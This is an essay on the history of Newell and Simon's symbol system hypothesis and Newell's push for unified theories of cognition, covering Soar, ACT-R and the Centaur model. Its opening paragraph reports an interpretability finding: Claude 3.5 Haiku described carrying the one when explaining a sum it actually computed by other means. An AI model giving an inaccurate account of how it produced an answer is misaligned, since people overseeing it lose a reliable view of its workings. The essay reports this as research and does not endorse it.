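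Researchers can now examine the computations inside a trained network, and their findings give some support to both sides. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer, another determined that a 6 and a 9 give a final digit of 5, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model generated an explanation of the schoolbook method of carrying the one. It had not used that symbolic procedure, although the second pathway does something close to looking up a fact about digits.

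Yukang Yang, Taylor Webb and colleagues found something more like a symbol system the same year, in the language model Llama 3 70B. They gave it sequences of arbitrary words that followed a pattern such as ABA, and asked it to complete a new sequence. Some early components of the network converted the words into something like the variables A and B. Later components predicted which variable came next, and others retrieved the word it stood for. This is close to what Newell and Simon called designation, and nobody had programmed it in. The task was very simple, though, and the result doesn't show that a model uses variables for everything it does.

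This evidence has weakened the idea that programmers must supply the symbols, which guided many AI researchers for decades. Newell and Simon's own wording is easier to defend. They wrote that an intelligent system "will prove upon analysis" to be a physical symbol system, and a network that has learned to use variables might still turn out to be one.

### Brooks's robots and Nilsson's defence

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a different attack in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), calling the hypothesis "fundamentally flawed". He thought it encouraged researchers to build reasoning programs and assume that someone else would deliver a camera system that turned the world into neat symbols. But the right description of a scene depends on the task. A robot reaching for bananas must know where they are, while one deciding whether they are rotten needs different information. Brooks proposed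 connecting sensors directly to action instead, on the principle that "the world is its own best model".

His robot Herbert wandered around offices at MIT and collected empty soda cans from people's desks. The part that found cans drove the robot until the arm lined up with a can, but it sent no signal to the arm that a can was there. The arm began to move when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. Herbert would therefore also take a can that a person handed to it, although nobody had planned for that.

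Brooks also appealed to evolution. Life took about three billion years to get from single cells to insects, but people have had writing for only about 5,000 years, so he inferred that reasoning is fairly simple once a creature can move and sense. He considered the alternative that progress sped up because evolution had discovered symbols, but replied that robots built on symbols performed worse than his.

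Brooks had a fair point about robots in 1990, but his machines did no algebra and held no conversations. He acknowledged this when he wrote that the two approaches looked "somewhat complementary", and he used the elephant in his title to argue for patience, since an elephant's intelligence is worth studying even though it can't play chess. Two of his robots, Tom and Jerry, ran on a chip with 256 logic gates, far too few for a physical symbol system even on the weak reading. They don't refute the necessity claim, however, because they were toy cars that chased things and were not generally intelligent. A more advanced robot, Toto, made maps in which particular parts of its network corresponded to particular places, which looks rather like what Newell and Simon called designation.

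Three decades after the lecture, the Stanford AI researcher Nils Nilsson addressed objections of this kind in *The Physical Symbol System Hypothesis* (2007), including the claims that symbols must be grounded in the world, that intelligence needs non-symbolic processing, and that brains are not computers. The grounding objection is weaker than it looks, because the 1976 definition already requires that a system be able to affect what its symbols designate, or to act in ways that depend on it. Nilsson accepted that some intelligent systems need non-symbolic processes, but he thought that these supplement symbols and don't replace them. That was easier to believe in 2007, before neural networks could write fluent prose and solve equations.

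### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle made a different argument against the sufficiency claim. His thought experiment in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) imagines a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to match shapes with shapes and pass back answers. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but the man understands none of them. Searle argued that the man does everything a computer does when it runs a program, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

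One reply is that the man is only a part, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This is the weakest step in the argument, because people are unaware of much that goes on inside them, including most of what their brains do when they recognise a word. Another reply puts the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, so that its symbols are connected to things. Searle answered that the man in the room would receive more symbols, without knowing that some came from a camera.

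Even if Searle is right, his argument doesn't refute the hypothesis as Newell and Simon first stated it. They made a claim about intelligent *action*, which they said we can recognise "by its effects", and Searle assumes that the room's answers are perfect. His argument does threaten the bolder version in *Physical symbol systems* (1980), which Newell wrote for the first conference on cognitive science. There he proposed that the symbols in such a system include the ones people use every day. He wrote that in this way "mind enters into the physical universe", and he ranked the idea with the theory of evolution. Robert Port, who collected these passages for his students in *‘Physical Symbol Systems’ and Human Cognition*, remarked that Newell almost defines the position that Searle attacks. Measuring what a machine can do won't settle that dispute, because both sides could accept the same results.

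### What Newell expected machines to do

In *Fairytales*, a talk at a Carnegie Mellon dinner in September 1976, Newell called computing the technology of enchantment because it could put intelligent behaviour into "all the nooks and crannies of our world" (Newell, 1976). He thought it would bring about a world with brakes that know how to stop on a wet road, instruments that converse with their users, bridges that watch over the people crossing them, streetlights that know the way, and little boxes that work out your income tax.

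Newell gave no dates and spoke of what computers made possible, so this prediction was looser than those of 1957, but it has held up well. Anti-lock brakes, tax software and talking assistants are ordinary products. People who are lost get the help he described from a phone rather than a streetlight. Only the prediction about bridges is partly unfulfilled, since some have sensors that monitor their condition and many do not. Nilsson quoted the talk in his history of the field, in the chapter *Ubiquitous Artificial Intelligence* (2013), and judged that significant parts of AI, if not "full AI", were already everywhere.

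Newell (1985) also expected AI to change science. He wrote that as scientists came to understand the information processes in their own work, they would increasingly build systems to do the observing, experimenting and theorising, which would blur the line between AI and the rest of science. For decades this happened only in a few narrow areas, but AI systems now do a substantial share of research, most visibly in mathematics.

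In private, Newell seems to have gone further. In the mid-1970s people liked to say that machines would do what they did best and humans would do what *they* did best. McCorduck (2019), in *This Could Be Important*, recalls that Newell repeated this line to her and then called it "bullshit". Machines would keep getting smarter, he said, and "There won't be much left for humans to do." McCorduck knew him well and interviewed him at length for her history of AI, but she published this remark more than forty years later. She quotes her journal for some of their other conversations but not for this one, so the wording may be inexact.

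## Did psychology get the unified theory that Newell called for in 1990?

Newell's last large claim was about psychology rather than machines. It grew out of a complaint he first made at a symposium in 1972, where he had to comment on papers by some of the experimental psychologists he most admired. *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (Newell, 1972) praised the papers, but in it Newell told the speakers that he could not see how their work would ever fit together into a whole.

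### Twenty questions with nature

Newell listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying, from the moon illusion to the speed at which people search a memorised list. He also listed 24 either-or questions that they used to explain such findings, such as whether a trait comes from nature or nurture and whether there are one or two memory stores. He estimated that psychologists would add about a hundred phenomena and forty questions in another thirty years, but that the issues would only get "muddier and muddier".

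Newell's example came from an article he had just received. When people hear three items in the left ear and, at the same time, three different ones in the right, they find it easier to report all the items from one ear and then those from the other than to report them in pairs. Psychologists had written hundreds of papers about this over 18 years, and the new article offered yet another explanation.

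Newell thought the main trouble was that people can do the same task by different methods. He told experimenters never to average over methods. If ten people each master a task suddenly, but at different moments, their average performance forms a smooth learning curve that describes none of them.

Newell suggested three remedies. Psychologists could write programs that carry out a whole experimental task, study one complex task such as chess completely, or build a single program that takes the instructions for many small experiments and performs them all. Simon disagreed with the diagnosis and argued a few years later that psychologists could win at twenty questions.

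### What Newell claimed in 1990

Newell called for unified theories of cognition in the William James Lectures, which he gave at Harvard in the spring of 1987 and turned into the book *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990). Such a theory would explain the whole range of human thinking with one set of mechanisms. Newell argued that psychology had enough solid findings and good enough tools to start building these theories, but he wrote, "I do not say they are here". In *Précis of Unified theories of cognition* (1992), he repeated that the field was not ready to settle on one theory and that "there must be multiple attempts". He offered Soar, a single program, as an example to show that a unified theory could be built.

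Newell's 1990 call for a unified theory was much more cautious than the 1958 forecast that most psychological theories would become programs. It set no deadline and did not predict that psychologists would follow the advice. The book ended by recommending that researchers build several unified theories, work on them in large groups, collect results in databases to serve as benchmarks, and find practical applications.

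The claims about Soar itself were riskier because experiments can contradict each of them. If Soar is right, all goal-directed thinking is a search through possible situations, one mechanism accounts for all learning, and mental steps take roughly predictable times.

In *SOAR*, finished in December 1986, Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987) wrote that Soar's use as a psychological theory was "not yet well developed". By then Soar had solved standard puzzles and done about a quarter of the work of R1, an industrial program with 3,300 rules for configuring computers. It could not yet interact with an outside environment or recover when it learned a rule that was too general.

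### How Soar works

Soar is a cognitive architecture, the set of fixed mechanisms that underlie all of a mind's particular skills. An architecture does nothing until someone adds knowledge to it. *A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition* (Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom, 1996) compares an architecture to a word processor, which offers the same commands whatever document someone writes.

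Soar treats every task as a search in a problem space, which consists of possible situations, called states, and the operators that change one state into another. In a task with toy blocks, a state is an arrangement of the blocks and an operator moves one of them.

Soar holds the current state in working memory and its skills in production rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes the cycle that uses them. Soar first takes in information from its surroundings. All the rules that match the situation then fire in parallel, some proposing operators and others creating preferences among them. A fixed procedure uses these preferences to select one operator, further rules apply it, and Soar sends any commands to the outside world before the cycle repeats.

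Suppose the goal is a tower with block A on B and B on C, and all three blocks start on the table.

1. Rules propose two operators, because each would put a block where the goal requires it: move A onto B, and move B onto C.
2. No rule prefers one to the other, so Soar has reached an impasse. It automatically sets up a subgoal, which is to choose between the two moves.
3. Working on the subgoal, Soar tries out each move in its memory without touching the blocks. Moving A onto B would cover B, which still has to move. Moving B onto C causes no such problem, because C is already in place.
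4. Soar records a preference for moving B onto C. This resolves the impasse, and the subgoal disappears.
5. Soar traces back through its reasoning to find which facts about the original situation produced the preference. It stores them as the conditions of a new rule: if the goal requires X on Y and Y on Z, Z is in place, and both moves are possible, prefer moving Y onto Z.

This last step is called chunking. The next time Soar has to build a tower, from blocks D, E and F, the new rule fires at once, without an impasse. A problem that took several steps of reasoning the first time now takes one. Soar also reaches an impasse if no rule proposes an operator, or if it can't directly carry out the operator it has selected, and it can learn from those cases in the same way.

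### How long a thought takes

Newell also tied Soar to the speed of the brain. He divided human action into bands, with each level inside a band roughly ten times slower than the one below it.

| Band | Duration | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | up to about 10 milliseconds | a neuron fires in about 1 ms, and a small circuit of neurons acts in about 10 ms |
| Cognitive | about 100 milliseconds to 10 seconds | a person makes one simple choice, or completes a small task |
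| Rational | minutes to hours | a person works through a problem |
| Social | days to months | people carry out plans together |

People can do something recognisably intelligent in about a second. If a neural circuit takes 10 milliseconds per step, the brain has time for only about a hundred sequential steps, which rules out any theory that requires thousands of them. Newell matched the firing of a Soar rule to about 10 milliseconds and a full decision cycle to about 100 milliseconds.

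### Comparing Soar with people

Newell used an experiment by the psychologist Saul Sternberg in which people memorise a short list of digits, see another digit and say whether it was on the list. Each extra digit on the list adds about 38 milliseconds to the time they take to answer. On Newell's scale that is too fast for a series of deliberate choices, so people can't be deciding to check each digit in turn, but several other explanations remain possible.

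A second comparison was about practice. In 1963 Robert Seibel gave people ten lights and ten keys and asked them to press the keys that matched whichever lights came on. There are 1,023 possible patterns. Over tens of thousands of trials, their times fell from more than a second to less than half a second. They followed, at least roughly, a power law:

time = B × N^(−α)

Here N is the number of trials so far, B is a constant, and α determines how fast people improve. If α is 0.3, every doubling of practice cuts the time by about 19%, so someone who takes 1 second after 1,000 trials takes 0.81 seconds after 2,000 and 0.66 after 4,000.

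Chunking explains why improvement slows. Small groups of lights come up often, so a learner soon has a rule for each of them. Larger groups save more time but come up rarely. Rosenbloom and Newell built a chunking program before they used the idea in Soar, and the program's times on Seibel's task fell in a similar way.

This was probably Newell's most impressive result, but later work weakened it. In 2000 Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort examined thousands of individual learning curves and found that an exponential curve usually fitted them better than a power law. Averaging over people had helped to create the power law, a kind of error Newell had warned about in 1972.

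Newell also compared Soar with people recalling abbreviations for computer commands. He and Bonnie John predicted their response times by counting the mental steps each abbreviation required. Other comparisons covered typing, logic puzzles, understanding sentences and children's reasoning about a balance beam. He admitted these accounts varied "in depth and adequacy". The range was unusual for one theory, but specialists in any of these topics could find more detailed models elsewhere.

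### The critics of 1992 to 1995

The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the précis in 1992 with many commentaries. The philosopher Patrick Suppes doubted that the mind uses problem spaces for everything. He thought it might consist of many separate modules, only a few of which work by search, and he gave language learning as a likely exception.

Memory was another weak point. Laird's *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) confirms that Soar's working memory has no size limit, whereas people can hold only a few unrelated items in mind. Newell replied in 1992 that theorists of short-term memory had never shown that a person with the limits they proposed could function intelligently. That was a fair challenge, but it did not explain why people forget things, such as a phone number, that Soar would retain.

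Newell died in July 1992, so Rosenbloom and Laird had to respond for him when the journal *Artificial Intelligence* ran its reviews of the book the next year. Marvin Minsky, one of the reviewers, had long seen the mind as a society of many agents and was suspicious of explaining it with so few mechanisms. Rosenbloom and Laird's general position was that a theorist should look for the smallest set of components common to all thinking, and they set it out again with Lehman.

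Soar's later development supports the critics on this point. Laird and others have since added separate memories for facts and for past events, a system for mental images, and learning from rewards. Soar still chooses operators in the same cycle, but chunking is no longer its only way of learning.

Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice criticised the method itself in *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995). They argued that Newell had not shown how to avoid the problems of the grand theories of the 1930s, when psychologists such as Clark Hull tried to explain all behaviour with a few laws of learning. They also raised the problem of irrelevant specification. A programmer has to settle thousands of details before a program will run, including many that the theory does not specify. If the program then behaves like a person, it is hard to tell whether the theory or one of those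 details produced the match. Cooper and Shallice did not think this made unified theories impossible, but it makes a running program weaker evidence than Newell had hoped.

### ACT-R and the Newell Test

Newell had asked for several theories, and one serious rival to his own already existed. John Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon, had published ACT* in 1983, and Newell regarded it as the first unified theory of cognition. Anderson later developed it into ACT-R.

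ACT-R also runs on production rules, but only one fires at a time, and each takes about 50 milliseconds. As *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) explains, the rules can match only the contents of a few small buffers, such as the current goal or a fact just retrieved from memory. Each fact has a level of activation that determines whether ACT-R can retrieve it and how long that takes. Activation rises when ACT-R uses a fact and then decays, so ACT-R forgets. The times for rules and retrievals also give it a timing prediction for every task.

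In 2003 Anderson and Christian Lebiere proposed a "Newell Test". Newell had twice published lists of 13 things that a theory of the mind must account for. Anderson and Lebiere reduced them to 12 criteria and graded ACT-R and classical connectionism (the neural network models of the 1980s and 1990s) on each.

| Grade | ACT-R | Classical connectionism |
|---|---|---|
| Best | acting at human speed | fitting the brain |
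| Better | flexibility, adaptive behaviour, handling the unexpected, learning | adaptive behaviour, language, learning, child development |
| Mixed | using vast knowledge, combining knowledge | flexibility, handling the unexpected |
| Worse | language, self-awareness, child development, fitting the brain | human speed, using vast knowledge, combining knowledge, self-awareness |
| Worst | evolution | evolution |

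The grades compare each theory's strengths only with its own weaknesses, so they can't show which theory is better. Anderson and Lebiere chose this scheme because they did not think it right to grade their own theory against another, and they did not grade Soar. The test is more useful as a list of neglected work, and it shows that 13 years after Newell's book a leading unified theory still explained little about language or child development.

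Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom took a further step in 2017 with the Common Model of Cognition, an outline of what Soar, ACT-R and a newer architecture called Sigma share. It includes a working memory, separate long-term memories for facts and skills, and a basic cycle of about 50 milliseconds. Researchers have since compared its structure with brain scans. In writing it, builders of rival theories recorded what they agreed on, which is the kind of accumulation Newell wanted. But the model is an abstract specification that leaves out much of what a full theory would have to explain. Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom also all came from the small community that already shared Newell's approach.

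### What became of Soar

Soar, Newell's candidate theory of the mind, has become mostly a tool for building software. According to *Introduction*, the opening page of its manual, Soar has been in use since 1983 and has reached version 9.6.5. One of its engineering successes came in the late 1990s, when Soar programs flew simulated aircraft in a military exercise with 5,000 participants, some of them human pilots. Laird wrote in 2022 that work on Soar had focused mainly on AI agents, although some researchers still used it for detailed models of human behaviour.

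Some recent projects connect Soar to language models. In *CogRec* (2025), a system that recommends products, when Soar reaches an impasse it queries a language model, and chunking turns the answer into a permanent rule. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses language models to write Soar's rules from descriptions in ordinary language. Both use Newell's mechanisms for a new purpose, but neither tests whether people think that way.

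### Centaur

The most ambitious recent attempt to cover many experiments with one model came from outside this tradition. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) started with a version of the language model Llama that has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments with about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices. *Nature* published a revised version of the paper in 2025.

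The team turned every experiment into text. In one task, people press a button when they see one colour and do nothing when they see another. The transcript gives the instructions and records, trial by trial, which colour appeared, whether the person pressed the button and how quickly. Centaur predicts the person's next response from the transcript up to that point. On data held back from training, it predicted people's responses better than models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. It also did well on some new versions of the tasks.

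Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, reply that Centaur models behaviour but leaves out cognition. A theory such as ACT-R rules out certain results, such as people remembering long lists better than short ones. Centaur could learn to predict that result as easily as the real pattern if someone trained it on suitable data. Its reaction times are also just numbers it predicts as text, unrelated to how long it takes to compute an answer.

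Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested this kind of objection in 2025 and found that Centaur could recall a list of 256 digits, while people manage about seven. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes the more general point that a test of outputs alone can't distinguish a system that thinks like a person from one that gets the same answers in another way.

Some of Orr and colleagues' arguments are weaker. They point out that Centaur has 7,000 parameters for every choice in its data, but a model that had only memorised its training data would do badly on held-out data. Their title also goes too far, because Bowers's digit test shows that Centaur can be wrong about people. The main problem is that when Centaur fails, nobody knows which assumption to give up. Several of the critics, including Lebiere, have spent their careers on cognitive architectures, so they have a stake in the answer.

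Binz and colleagues have a partial reply. In one decision task, they looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and a simpler model did not. This helped them write a short, readable model that predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur. A model without a theory can therefore help researchers find one, at least for a single task.

Centaur's developers also claimed that it was the first model to satisfy most of Newell's criteria. Orr and colleagues accept only three for the trained model: using a great deal of knowledge, coping with the unexpected and using language. They reject four outright, including learning from the environment. They say Centaur fails that one because its parameters no longer change once training ends. They seem to be right about this, since Newell wanted a theory of a mind that learns while it acts.

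Centaur comes very close to the single program that Newell described in 1972, since it reads the instructions for many small experiments and then responds. But Newell wanted to use such a program to find out which methods people use and what fixed mechanisms underlie them. Centaur's predictions don't show us either, so it is not yet a unified theory in his sense.

### How far psychology followed Newell

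Newell was right that people could build theories this broad. Soar and ACT-R have each lasted for decades and covered tasks that psychologists used to study separately, and their builders now agree on a basic outline. But most psychologists did not join them. Orr and colleagues, who wish it were otherwise, write that cognitive scientists still tend to work on one slice of phenomena or at one level of explanation. They also compared the phenomena Newell discussed in the early 1970s with those in a 2024 book on Bayesian models, which treat thinking as reasoning with probabilities, and found almost no overlap. Newell had feared this, because a field that accumulates knowledge should keep explaining its old findings along with the new ones.

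The field has moved furthest on Newell's request for shared data. Psych-101 closely resembles the database of results he recommended in 1990, and anyone can now use it to test a theory against 160 experiments at once. Binz and colleagues included no Soar or ACT-R models in their comparison, so their results don't show how well the theories Newell inspired would do.
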